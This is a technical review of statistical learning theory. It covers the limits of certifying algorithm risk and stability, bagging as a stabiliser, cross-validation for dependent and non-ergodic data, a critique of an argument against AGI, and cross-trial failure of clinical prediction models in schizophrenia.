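Luo and Barber's simple test on separate batches nearly reaches the bound, even though it uses the data wastefully. With two batches of 5,000, the analyst trains on 4,999 examples from each and tests on the remaining one. An algorithm with an error rate of exactly 20% gets both test examples right 64% of the time. To keep false certificates to 5%, the analyst can certify only a random 7.8% of the algorithms that get both right, so a perfect algorithm passes 7.8% of the time.

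More batches make the test useful. An algorithm with a 20% error rate gets fourteen out of fourteen predictions right only 4.4% of the time, so fourteen correct predictions are enough to certify an error rate below 20%. However, 10,000 examples make fourteen batches only if each training set has at most 713 examples, and the certificate applies only to the algorithm trained on that many examples. Its risk is probably higher than it would be with 5,000.

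By contrast, training once on 5,000 examples and testing on the other 5,000 estimates that one model's error rate with a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points.

The bound applies to tests that must be valid for every algorithm, including one with a hidden trigger. Few real packages contain such a trigger, but a training procedure that breaks down on a rare kind of outlier would have much the same effect. Someone who knows how the algorithm works can do better. Luo and Barber note that for nearest-neighbour methods, the algorithm risk is fairly straightforward to estimate even if the distribution is unknown.

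### Assuming that the algorithm is stable

An analyst might be willing to assume stability and require validity only for stable algorithms. Luo and Barber's $\beta_2$ is the root-mean-square change in the loss when one training example is removed. Let $\beta_1$ be the average size of that change and $B$ the largest possible loss. They prove that assuming only $\beta_1 \le 2B/n$, or only $\beta_2 \le 2B/\sqrt n$, leaves the bound on power exactly the same. For $n = 5{,}000$ and $B = 1$, these limits are 0.0004 and 0.028.

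The trigger algorithm shows why such an assumption is too weak. Dropping one example changes its model only if that example was the trigger, which happens about 1 time in 22,400. Its $\beta_1$ is therefore about 0.00004 and its $\beta_2$ about 0.007, both well within the limits. Yet its model risk is 0% for 80% of training sets and 100% for the other 20%, a standard deviation of 40 percentage points.

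The difficulty disappears if $\beta_2$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The typical distance between model risk and algorithm risk is at most $\sqrt n\,\beta_2$, so model risk then converges to algorithm risk. Different training sets give models with nearly the same risk, and the analyst can estimate the algorithm risk by training and testing one model. Austern and Zhou's central limit theorem for algorithm risk assumes roughly this much stability. Luo and Barber find no level of stability that makes the algorithm risk easier to certify while different training sets still give models of different quality.

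Comparing two algorithms is no easier. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between their algorithm risks and $\Delta^{\max}$ the largest difference that any two models could have. For a test that may wrongly declare the second algorithm better with probability at most $\alpha$, the power is at most about

$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\Delta^{\max}}\right)^{N/n}.$$

With 10,000 examples, training sets of 5,000 and $\Delta^{\max} = 1$, a valid test detects a true difference of 5 percentage points at most 5.5% of the time. Because $\Delta$ can't exceed $\Delta^{\max}$, the test detects a difference between any two algorithms at most 20% of the time. Luo and Barber derive these limits by treating the two algorithms as a single algorithm that makes two predictions, with a loss that is low when the second prediction is better.

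This bound doesn't change if we assume that both algorithms are stable, or that the difference between their losses is stable, which can be true even if neither algorithm is stable by itself. The limit on testing claims about the algorithms therefore applies even to pairs without the relative instability of the Lasso comparison. Luo and Barber leave open whether some other mild assumption would make such claims testable.

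### Certifying stability itself

Kim and Barber asked whether data can at least show that an algorithm is stable. They call an algorithm $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-stable for a distribution $P$ and training size $n$ if

$$\Pr\left[\,\big|\hat f_n(X) - \hat f_{n-1}(X)\big| > \varepsilon\right] \le \delta,$$

where $X$ is a new input and $\hat f_{n-1}$ comes from the same data and seed with one example removed. Unlike $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, this version concerns the prediction and not the loss.

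Prediction intervals are one reason to want such a certificate. The jackknife puts an interval around a new prediction, with a width based on the leave-one-out errors. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) recounts two earlier results about this method. For one specially built unstable algorithm, the interval never contains the true outcome. But if the algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-stable, the analyst can guarantee a miss rate of at most $\alpha$ by widening the interval by $\varepsilon$ on each side and aiming for a miss rate of $\alpha - 2\sqrt\delta$. For 90% intervals, this requires $\delta$ below 0.0025.

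Write $\delta^*$ for the true probability that the prediction moves by more than $\varepsilon$, and $\kappa$ for the number of independent training sets that the data provide, roughly $N/n$. Kim and Barber prove that any black-box test that certifies unstable algorithms with probability at most $\alpha$ has

$$\text{power} \le \alpha\left(\frac{1 - \delta^*}{1 - \delta}\right)^{\kappa}.$$

Their simple test splits the data into separate training sets, trains on each one with and without its last example, and counts how often the prediction moves by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\kappa$ is a whole number and the test certifies stability only when no prediction moves that far, it reaches the bound exactly.

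An analyst who wants to verify stability at the full sample size has $\kappa = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the test's power is at most 5.6%. Two runs of the algorithm reach that limit, and further runs on resampled data don't raise it. At the same $\alpha$, certifying a perfectly stable algorithm every time takes 29 independent training sets for $\delta = 0.1$ and 1,197 for $\delta = 0.0025$. If $n$ is 5,000, 1,197 training sets contain nearly six million examples.

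Inspecting the fitted models or knowing that the algorithm always returns a linear function hardly helps, because the difficulty lies in how the algorithm gets from data to model. Estimating $\delta^*$ instead of asking for a yes-or-no verdict doesn't help either, because a valid upper bound on $\delta^*$ would give a valid test.

Kim and Barber's argument depends on the analyst being unable to try every possible value of the data. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended it to finite sets of values and to limited computing budgets. If the analyst can afford to feed the algorithm $B_{\text{train}}$ training examples over all runs together, the power is at most

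$$\alpha\left(\frac{1 - \delta^*}{1 - \delta}\right)^{B_{\text{train}}/n},$$

however much data there is. With ten full-size runs and $\delta = 0.1$, that is 14%. This limit comes from randomised algorithms, which may be unstable only for a small share of seeds that ten runs would probably miss.

When data are scarce, the limit due to the data can loosen only if the budget is large enough to cover the possible inputs or the possible labels. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million possible inputs, which about 210 runs of 5,000 examples could cover. With 300 features there are about $10^{90}$, so the limit holds for any realistic budget. Luo and Barber conclude that, with limited data, essentially only an exhaustive search can certify stability.

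Kim and Barber suggest testing for a weaker property. The jackknife argument needs the algorithm to be stable only when one more random example is added to the training data the analyst already has. A test of that property might have more power, but they leave the question open.

### Building stability in

An analyst can add stability to an algorithm instead of testing for it. Bagging, which Leo Breiman proposed in 1996, trains the algorithm on many random subsamples, or "bags", of the training examples and averages the predictions. Random forests do this with decision trees. Let $p$ be the probability that a bag contains a given example, which is $1/2$ if each bag is a random half of the data.

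Soloff and colleagues proved that bagging makes any algorithm stable if its predictions lie between 0 and 1. They use a stronger definition than Kim and Barber's. For every training set and every test input, removing an example must change the prediction by more than $\varepsilon$ for at most a share $\delta$ of the $n$ training examples. With unlimited bags, this holds whenever

$$\delta\,\varepsilon^2 \ge \frac{1}{4(n-1)}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

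The theorem holds for any algorithm and any data, including data that are not i.i.d. For 5,000 examples and half-size bags, it guarantees that at most 5% of the examples can each change a given prediction by more than 0.032.

The proof shows that the training examples have to share a limited amount of influence.

1. Removing example $i$ from the data leaves the average over the bags that do not contain it. The prediction therefore changes by the covariance between "the bag contains $i$" and the bag's prediction, divided by $1 - p$.
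2. Whether a bag contains one example is almost unrelated to whether it contains another. Each example therefore accounts for its own part of the variance of the bags' predictions, and the parts can't add up to more than the whole.
3. Numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. The squared changes, summed over all $n$ examples, are therefore at most about $\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$.

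When each bag holds half the data, this sum is 1/4 for a data set of any size, so at most about 25 examples can each move a given prediction by more than 0.1.

The formula's guarantee can't be made much stronger without further assumptions, since Soloff and colleagues constructed an algorithm whose bagged version is not stable at about a third of the guaranteed level. Getting close to the formula in practice takes many bags. In the case with 5,000 examples, about 8,800 bags guarantee stability only at twice the formula's $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Soloff and colleagues consider so many bags unrealistic in most applications.

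In simulations, each bagged fit used 10,000 bags, each half the size of the training set. Logistic regression with 500 examples and 200 features was highly unstable by itself and very stable after bagging. With 1,000 examples it was already stable, and it stayed stable after bagging even though each bag had only 500 examples, a size at which logistic regression by itself had been highly unstable. Bagging also stabilised a deep regression tree and improved the stability of a small neural network whose instability had slightly exceeded the theoretical limit.

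Bagging also solves the problem with the parity rule, whose leave-one-out error estimate is always 0% or 100%. On coin-flip labels, about half of all half-size bags have labels that sum to an odd number, so the bagged rule predicts almost exactly 0.5 for every input. Its squared error and its leave-one-out estimate are both 0.25. The guarantee is lost if the averaged prediction is rounded to a hard label, because a tiny change near 0.5 can flip the label.

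Smaller bags give more stability, and can make an unknown algorithm stable enough that its algorithm risk is easy to estimate. Suppose the loss is the absolute error, which changes by no more than the prediction does. The sum in step 3 then limits $\beta_2$, and by Luo and Barber's inequality the typical distance between model risk and algorithm risk is at most about $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. This bound is 0.5 for half-size bags, which is too large to be useful, but 0.05 for bags of 50 examples out of 5,000. With the smaller bags, the analyst could train one bagged model, test it on held-out data, and use the result to estimate the algorithm risk to within about 0.05. This doesn't contradict the limits on black-box tests, because the analyst knows the outer part of the algorithm, the averaging.

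Soloff and colleagues also show the limits of the guarantee. A few training examples can still have a large influence. If an algorithm memorises its training inputs, removing one example can change the bagged prediction at that example's input by the full $p$. For algorithms with unbounded predictions, $\varepsilon$ must grow with the spread of predictions across bags. The analyst can limit that spread by clipping each prediction to the range of the training outcomes.

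The guarantee for jackknife intervals is still weak at moderate sample sizes. With 5,000 examples, half-size bags and $\delta = 0.0004$, the analyst would aim for a miss rate of 6% instead of 10% and widen the interval by 0.35 on each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. With five million examples, the extra width on each side is 0.011.

### Other kinds of averaging

*Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (Barber and Samworth, September 2026) extends the theory to any method that averages an algorithm's output over randomly altered versions of its data, and to any kind of disturbance to those data. Its general bound depends on how well the random alterations mask the disturbance, not on the algorithm. When the method is bagging and the disturbance is the removal of one example, the bound reproduces the formula of Soloff and colleagues.

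If the disturbance is a corrupted value, the analyst can average the algorithm's output over copies of the data with random noise added. Suppose the data are 10,000 values between −1 and 1, and one value at a random position is replaced by another in that range. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2, the averaged output typically changes by less than 0.007. That is a lot of noise for values this small, so many algorithms would learn less from the noisy copies.

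For missing data, the analyst can average over copies with further entries deleted. Deleting about $\lambda$ times as much as was already missing limits the mean squared change to about $1/\lambda$ at best. If 1% of the data are missing, deleting entries until about 10% of each copy is missing still allows a typical change of 0.32.

### Stable but wrong

None of these guarantees concerns accuracy. Barber and Samworth point out that an algorithm that always returns the same output is perfectly stable. Bagging can also leave a bad algorithm no more accurate. The memorising rule of Rakhlin and colleagues predicts 0 for every input outside its training set, and so does its bagged version. On those inputs both are perfectly stable, and both are always wrong if all true labels are 1. Barber and Samworth leave open how much performance an algorithm loses when different kinds of averaging are used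 to stabilise it.

Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, weigh accuracy and stability against each other when choosing an algorithm's settings. Analysts usually pick the settings with the lowest cross-validation score. If they try many settings, the winner probably owes part of its low score to luck, and the chosen model then does worse on new data than its score suggests. Cory-Wright and Gómez instead minimise

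$$\hat R^{\mathrm{CV}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\hat\mu(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the settings. To get $\hat\mu$, they compare the model trained on all the data with each model trained without one fold, average the absolute change in loss over all examples, and take the largest of these averages. They choose the weight $\lambda$ by an outer round of cross-validation.

They motivate the extra term with an upper bound on the test error, equal to the cross-validation score plus a quantity that grows with instability. The bound is too loose to use. For losses between 0 and 1, five folds and 90% confidence, it adds at least 1 to the score even if the algorithm is perfectly stable.

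The evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments with 13 real data sets, each split ten times into 90% for training and 10% for testing. Using the method instead of ordinary cross-validation lowered the average squared error by about 4% both for sparse ridge regression, which limits how many features the model may use, and for single decision trees. It made no difference for XGBoost, which adds up many small trees. The method picked the same XGBoost settings as ordinary cross-validation in 91.5% of cases, probably because XGBoost was already stable.

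For sparse ridge regression, the error fell by 10% on average on the nine data sets with more examples than features, but rose by 5.9% on the other four. Without one data set of 44 examples, where the error fell from 0.472 to 0.229, the published averages show practically no overall gain for sparse regression. For decision trees, most of the improvement came from two of the data sets with more features than examples.

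The new scores were much more accurate. For sparse ridge regression, the ordinary cross-validation score of the chosen settings was 21.8% below the error on the test data, whereas the score from the new procedure was only 0.9% below it. Some of that improvement must come from the outer round of cross-validation, which tests each choice of settings on data not used to make the choice, but the experiments do not separate this effect from that of the stability term. The new procedure also increased the average run time for sparse regression from 15 seconds to almost ten minutes.

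## One data sequence drawn from a mixture of sources

Stability is a property of the learning algorithm. It does not ensure that the available data resemble the data the model will be applied to later, so even a very stable algorithm can have a misleading held-out score.

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and then flips it forever. The heads coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the tails coin lands heads 10% of the time. The learning algorithm predicts whichever side came up more often in its training flips.

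If the observed flips come from the heads coin, almost every random split produces the rule "always heads", with a held-out error of about 10%. This correctly estimates the rule's error on the rest of the sequence. For each new sequence, a coin is picked again, and the rule is wrong 10% of the time if it is the heads coin and 90% of the time if it is the tails coin.

| Question | Error |
|---|---|
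| How will "always heads" do on the rest of this sequence? | 10% |
| How will it do on one new sequence? | 10% or 90% |
| How will it do on average over new sequences? | 50% |
| How will the algorithm do if it retrains on each new sequence? | 10% |

No single sequence shows the 50%. A 90% confidence interval extends about 1.6 percentage points on either side of 10% with 1,000 flips and about 0.16 with 100,000, so more data only make the analyst more confident in a number 40 points from the 50%. Instability does not cause this gap, because replacing one of 100 flips can change the rule only if the flips are almost evenly divided, which happens in fewer than one heads-coin sequence in $10^{20}$.

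### The ergodic decomposition

The two coins are a simple case of the ergodic decomposition, a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann. It states that every stationary process is a mixture of stationary ergodic processes, called its ergodic components. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (Shalizi and Kontorovich, 2013) describes how such a process produces a realisation in two steps. First a component is chosen at random, and then that component generates the whole sequence. Each realisation therefore carries information about only one component. By Birkhoff's theorem, the time average still converges, but to the average of that component.

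De Finetti's theorem is a special case. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability, and de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. The coin flips are exchangeable. For example, heads then tails has the same probability, 0.09, as tails then heads. But the flips are not independent. Each flip has a 50% chance of heads over all sequences, so two heads in a row would have probability 0.25 if the flips were independent, but the actual probability is 0.41. A first head makes the heads coin more likely, which raises the chance of a second head from 50% to 82%.

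Once the coin is fixed, the flips are i.i.d., which is why random splits give the right answer for the sequence in hand.

### Which average a learner should aim at

Shalizi and Kontorovich work in the framework of PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". Its central requirement is that, with enough data, the average loss of every candidate model should be close to its true value at the same time. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of loss functions, one for each candidate model, so that $f(x)$ is the loss of one model on example $x$. Let $\bar f_n$ be the average of $f$ over the first $n$ examples, and $T(f)$ the value that this average should approach. The largest miss over all the candidate models is

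$$\Gamma_n = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F}\left|\,\bar f_n - T(f)\,\right|.$$

Learning succeeds if, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, some sample size guarantees that $\Gamma_n$ reaches $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. With i.i.d. data, $T(f)$ is simply the expected loss. With dependent data there are three candidates:

- The average over all realisations, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. For "always heads" this is 50%.
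- The expected loss on the next example given the data so far, $\mathbb{E}[f(X_{n+1}) \mid X_1, \dots, X_n]$. Vladimir Pestov proposed this target for what he called predictive PAC learning.
- The long-run average within the component that produced the data, $\mathbb{E}[f \mid \mathcal I]$. Here $\mathcal I$ is the collection of events that stay true or false along a whole sequence, such as "this is the heads coin".

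Shalizi and Kontorovich define predictive PAC learning using the long-run average. They object to Pestov's target because it changes with every new observation, so reaching it could require learning the full pattern of dependence in the process. They also reject the average over all realisations because it includes sequences the learner will never see. Test data must come from the same realisation as the training data, so only the future of that realisation matters. They found that Norbert Wiener had made a similar argument about weather forecasting in 1956.

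With this target, a mixture needs no more data than its components do. Suppose that $n$ examples are enough for every component $\mu$, so that $\Pr_\mu(\Gamma_n \ge \varepsilon) \le \delta$. If $\pi$ gives the probability of each component, the probability of failure under the mixture $\rho$ is the average of the failure probabilities:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\rho(\Gamma_n \ge \varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \pi}\left[\Pr\nolimits_\mu(\Gamma_n \ge \varepsilon)\right] \le \delta.$$

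With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a failure probability of 5%, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent draws, shows that 738 flips are enough for either of the two coins, and therefore for the mixture. Pestov's theorem for exchangeable data requires half the tolerance and a failure probability of $\delta\varepsilon$, here 0.25%, which takes 5,348 flips by the same inequality. No number of flips from one sequence would be enough for the 50% target.

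The theorem requires one sample size that works for every component. Ergodic processes can converge arbitrarily slowly, so Shalizi and Kontorovich also need a common limit on how long dependence lasts within the components. Their choice of target is right only for someone who stays with one realisation. A casino that plans to use "always heads" at many tables, each with its own coin, should care about the 50% instead.

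### Dependence that never fades

The mixing coefficient $\beta(k)$ measures how strongly a process depends on its past after $k$ steps. It is the largest change that knowing the entire past makes to the probability of any event at least $k$ steps ahead, averaged over possible pasts. A process is $\beta$-mixing if $\beta(k)$ goes to zero as $k$ grows.

Each coin by itself has $\beta(k) = 0$ at every distance, because its flips are independent. The mixture does not. An infinite past reveals the coin, and the coin determines the long-run frequency of heads for ever after. If component $i$ has probability $\pi_i$, learning that it is the true one raises its probability by $1 - \pi_i$, and this happens with probability $\pi_i$. Shalizi and Kontorovich conclude that the dependence remaining at any distance is

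$$\beta(\infty) = \sum_i \pi_i(1 - \pi_i).$$

The value is 0.5 for two equally likely coins and 0.9 for ten equally likely components. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the components form a continuum, as when the chance of heads can be any number between 0 and 1. An analyst cannot detect this dependence from one sequence, however long, because the sequence looks exactly like the output of a single component. Detecting it requires comparing several sequences.

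### Neighbouring data points within one component

Random splits can also be misleading when the data come from a single component, because neighbouring observations often depend on each other. Suppose a label is 0 or 1 and has a 1% chance of changing at each time step. This process is ergodic, and about half the labels in any long realisation are 1. The only input is the time, and the algorithm copies the label of the training example nearest in time.

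With 10,000 observations in five random folds, almost every test example has an immediate neighbour in the training set, so the error is about 1%. But when the algorithm predicts the 2,000 labels after the record ends, it can only copy the last recorded label, and its error is about 49%. Copying works only over short distances because knowing one label shifts the probability of a label $k$ steps later by $0.98^k/2$, which is also the process's $\beta(k)$.

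Blocked cross-validation corrects the estimate by cutting the sequence into contiguous blocks and holding out one at a time. With five blocks of 2,000, most test labels lie hundreds of steps from the nearest training example, and the error is about 48%. Labels near the edge of a block still have close neighbours in the training set, so hv-blocked cross-validation, a variant described in *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019), also removes the observations on either side of the test block from the training set. In the example, a gap of 200 steps brings the dependence below 0.01. If the gap is too large, too little training data remains and the model may underfit.

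Ordinary blocked cross-validation trains the model on data from both before and after the test block. *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) describes the alternative of training on the earlier blocks and testing only on the final one. This is closer to real forecasting but tests the model on only one stretch of time.

Dependence can also come from sources other than time. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) describes the same problem in environmental data, where random assignment puts neighbouring locations on both sides of the split. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, add herds of animals that move together and species that share ancestors. Across their simulations and case studies,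 block cross-validation was nearly always more appropriate than random splits for predicting new data. They recommend it wherever such structure exists, even if the fitted model's errors show no visible correlation.

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) reports on a model that predicts which lines of code programmers will soon remove, and its score depended on how the researchers split the data. Its concordance, the probability that it ranks two lines in the right order, was 0.83 with a split by file, about 0.75 with a split by commit (the batch of changes that introduced each line), and 0.72 on later data. Lines from one commit tend to be kept or removed together, and a split by file puts some of them in training and others in the test set. The model's inputs contained no information from the future, since all of them were known when the line was written.

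Random splits are sometimes appropriate for dependent data. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict the flight of small drones, notes that random splits may correctly estimate interpolation error. In the example with changing labels, 1% is the right figure for someone who wants to fill gaps in the record.

Holding out blocks of one sequence also cannot reveal the mixture's other components, because every block comes from the same component. Every block of a sequence from the heads coin gives an error of about 10%. To estimate the error on new sequences, an analyst needs several sequences and has to hold out whole ones. With patients from several clinical trials, for example, this means holding out whole trials.

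### A stability bound for dependent data

The classical proofs that stable algorithms generalise exchange a training example for a fresh one, which changes no expectation if the data are i.i.d. With dependent data the exchange fails, because the training example is tied to its neighbours and the fresh one is not. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, solved this by discarding the neighbours. Let $\hat\beta$ be the algorithm's uniform stability and $M$ the largest possible loss. For any distance $b$, the expected gap between the true error and the training error is at most

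$$(6b + 1)\,\hat\beta + 3M\beta(b).$$

The true error here is the expected loss on a future example given the training data, which allows future examples to depend on past ones.

1. To compare the loss on a training example with the loss on a future example, remove from the training set up to three stretches of $b$ points, around the training example and at the end of the sequence. By stability, this changes the two losses by at most $6b\hat\beta$ in total.
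2. The remaining pieces are at least $b$ steps apart. Treating them as independent costs at most $3M\beta(b)$.
3. The exchange of examples is now legitimate, and it costs $\hat\beta$, as with i.i.d. data.

A larger $b$ makes the pieces more nearly independent but removes more data. For 10,000 examples that depend on one another like the slowly changing labels, with $\hat\beta = 1/10{,}000$ and $M = 1$, the best $b$ is about 194 steps and the bound is 0.146, compared with 0.0001 for i.i.d. data. With a million examples and $\hat\beta$ a hundred times smaller, the bound for dependent data falls to about 0.003.

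Much of the loss is real, because slowly changing data contain less information. From the 10,000 labels, we can estimate the long-run share of 1s only about as precisely as we could from 101 independent labels.

If an analyst applied the bound to the two-coin mixture as a whole, $\beta(b)$ would never fall below 0.5. The second term alone would then be 1.5, more than the largest possible loss. If the analyst instead applied the bound to the one coin that produced the data, it would be the same as for i.i.d. data.

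### Inferring the component from context

A learner that has seen many sequences can do better than a fixed rule, because it can work out from the first few flips which coin it is predicting. With the two coins, predicting the side that has come up most often so far gives an error of 18% after one flip, 12% after three and 11% after five, while always predicting heads gives an average error of 50%.

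Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that language models adapt to their prompts because training to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a non-ergodic source rewards a model for identifying which component produced the text so far. They tested the idea on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each training sequence was a series of flips of one coin from a set of $N$ coins whose chances of heads were evenly spaced between 0 and 1.

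The theory predicts the loss at each position exactly, and the trained models came close to it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so a fair coin costs at least 0.693 per flip. For a very large set of coins, the formula gives the following losses on a fair coin:

| Flips seen | Expected loss on the next flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.752 |
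| 2 | 0.765 |
| 4 | 0.759 |

The loss rises at first because any early flips make the coin look biased. Later flips correct this, and the loss falls back towards 0.693. Averaged over all the coins, the loss after $\ell$ flips is about $1/(2\ell)$ higher than that of an observer who knows the coin's bias, so doubling the context halves the gap.

This decline is slow compared with what happens inside one quickly mixing component. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) bounds the loss from limiting a model to the last $M$ tokens of a stationary ergodic source. If the source has a memory of $N$ steps, the bound scales as $\alpha^{\lfloor M/N \rfloor}$, where $\alpha$ reflects how strongly the past persists. The bound therefore shrinks exponentially in $M$ when $\alpha < 1$.

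The coins have components in the exact sense, but for internet text the term is closer to an analogy, since documents are finite and nobody knows the process that generates them. Riechers and colleagues compare a text about Mr. Dursley and a text about Mr. Wonka to sequences from different sources, where the first mention of a name shows the reader which source the text came from.

*Learning the Ergodic Decomposition* (Al-Najjar and Shmaya, 2013) gives a more general guarantee. If an observer starts with correct probabilities for the components of a stationary process and updates them by Bayes' rule, its predictions of the next outcome become almost as good as if it knew the true component, in all but a vanishing share of periods. However, the observer needs those initial probabilities. A learner that has seen only one sequence from a heads coin has no evidence that a tails coin exists.

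### Does non-ergodicity defeat learning from past data?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use ergodicity to argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible. In their view, human beings and their environments are complex systems, which evolve, depend on context and generate non-ergodic behaviour. The justification for machine learning predictions assumes that training, test and deployment data come from one fixed distribution. If the process is non-ergodic, they write, the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution, and low error on past data guarantees nothing about the future.

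Theories of learning often assume ergodicity. In *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, for example, Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025) assume that the systems they forecast are ergodic and that the training data cover the whole stationary distribution, though they acknowledge that real systems may not meet these assumptions.

But the formal condition that Landgrebe and Smith write down, that the two distributions differ, describes a change of distribution. Non-ergodicity is a different property, and each can occur without the other:

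| Process | Ergodic? | Does "always heads" keep its 10% error? |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the heads coin for ever | yes | yes |
| Pick one of the two coins once, then flip it for ever | no | yes, if the heads coin was picked |
| Start with the heads coin, and swap coins with probability 1% before each flip | yes, in the long run | no, it rises to 50% |
| Flip the heads coin 1,000 times, then the tails coin for ever | not stationary | no, it jumps to 90% |

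A learner who has the heads coin is better off in the non-ergodic process than in the ergodic one that keeps swapping coins. Non-ergodicity doesn't prevent learning in Landgrebe and Smith's own numerical example either. In a gamble that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, wealth is non-ergodic, but the multipliers are i.i.d., so a learner can estimate their distribution to any desired accuracy, given enough past rounds.

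Shalizi and Kontorovich's choice of target answers the part of the argument that really concerns non-ergodicity, because a learner doesn't need to sample every component to predict the one it is in. But this answer applies only to stationary processes. Landgrebe and Smith also count a process as non-ergodic if its time average has no limit, which Birkhoff's theorem rules out for stationary processes. They probably have this non-stationary kind in mind, since their complex systems have no stable set of possible states. The ergodic decomposition does not cover such processes.

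They also predict that models will fail on token sequences absent from their training material. The coin experiments contradict a literal reading of this prediction. A fair coin can produce about $6 \times 10^{29}$ different sequences of 99 flips, so practically every fair-coin sequence in the tests was new to the models. They still predicted almost as well as the theory allows. The prediction is more plausible for sequences from a new kind of source. Riechers and colleagues restrict their theory to sources that the training data cover.

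The statistical argument also applies to any learner that relies on the past, including a human. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If so, either those processes contain regularities that a learner can use, or the brain does not depend on past data in the way the argument requires. To deny the same ability to machines, they need their separate claim that nobody can model the brain mathematically, which their argument about ergodicity does not establish.

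### When the component itself changes

In the remaining case, the last row of the table, no held-out score computed during the first 1,000 flips indicates that the swap is coming, however the analyst splits the data. Mohri and Rostamizadeh point out that if the distribution changes over time, even defining a model's true error becomes difficult, because the error depends on when it is evaluated.

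Stability makes recovery slower. An algorithm that retrains after every flip and predicts the majority of all flips so far needs about 1,000 flips of the tails coin before it changes its prediction. Until then it is wrong 90% of the time. An algorithm that uses only the last five flips usually changes after three or four. Its error is still only about 13% when the coins keep swapping, with a 1% chance of a swap before each flip. But replacing one of its five training examples can easily change its prediction, so it is much less stable.

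Some guarantees hold even for processes that change arbitrarily. Dawid and Tewari (2022), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, measure loss along the path the process actually takes, using the distribution of each observation given the ones before it. They show that a learner can do nearly as well, on average, as the best single rule from a given class, whatever the process, if and only if the class is learnable online, meaning that the same is possible on every sequence an adversary might choose. Online learnability is more demanding than learnability from i.i.d. data. For example, rules that predict 1 whenever a number exceeds some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1, so they are easy to learn from i.i.d. examples, but they are not learnable online.

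Even where the guarantee applies, it can be weak. If the coin changes halfway through a sequence, "always heads" and "always tails" are each wrong about half the time. A learner that matches the better of them satisfies the guarantee with an error of about 50%, while one that detects the change could get close to 10%.

How much value past data lose over time depends on the field. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) compared random five-fold cross-validation with tests that always train on earlier data and predict later data, correcting for the smaller training sets in the forward tests. On 14 data sets with genuine timestamps, random cross-validation gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average, though it gave a higher AUC on only 8 of them. On 92 data sets of currency prices, which served as a control, the difference was −0.006. The largest difference was for credit-card fraud, at 0.12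 on a sample of 20,000 transactions, but it fell to 0.013 on the full set of 284,000. These differences reflect both dependence between neighbouring observations and real change over time, so the effect of change alone was probably smaller. Past data stayed useful in most of these cases, although public data sets with limited time spans provide little evidence about rarer and more abrupt changes.

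## Predicting patients' response within one clinical trial and in the next

A clinical trial resembles one sequence from the two-coin mixture. All its patients met the same entry criteria and followed the same protocol, and a random split never puts a patient from another trial in the test set. Adam Chekroud of Yale and colleagues measured the effect of this in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (*Science*, 2024). They tried to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve after four weeks on an antipsychotic drug, first within one trial and then in others.

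### Five trials of antipsychotic drugs

The data came from five randomised trials that compared antipsychotics with placebo. The trials had 1,513 patients in total, according to Psychiatric News' *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance*. All five measured symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) and recorded outcomes at four weeks, Inside Precision Medicine reported. But they enrolled very different people. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) lists mean ages of 15, 36, 37, 37 and 70 for the five trials.

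Chekroud and colleagues trained a random forest on 137 features recorded before treatment and an elastic net on 217. An elastic net is a regression that can drop features, as the Lasso does. They tried four definitions of success, such as a 50% fall in the PANSS score. According to Psychiatric News, the models were 66% to 77% accurate in the trial that supplied their training data. On the other trials, no model beat the 50% that guessing achieves. When the researchers trained on four trials and tested on the fifth, accuracy was still only about 54%, whichever trial they held out.

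The range of 66% to 77% may include scores on patients the models had trained on. *Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018), an earlier analysis of the same design with 1,511 patients and 125 features, separates those scores from scores on other patients. An elastic net predicted whether a patient's PANSS score would fall by at least 25%. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of responders and the share of non-responders that the model gets right, so a model that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%.

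| Patients used for testing | Balanced accuracy, lowest to highest of the five trials |
|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 74.6% to 100% |
| Same trial, ten-fold cross-validation | 50% to 73.7% |
| Same trial, a random half held out | 48% to 60.6% |
| The other four trials | 50.5% to 54.2% |
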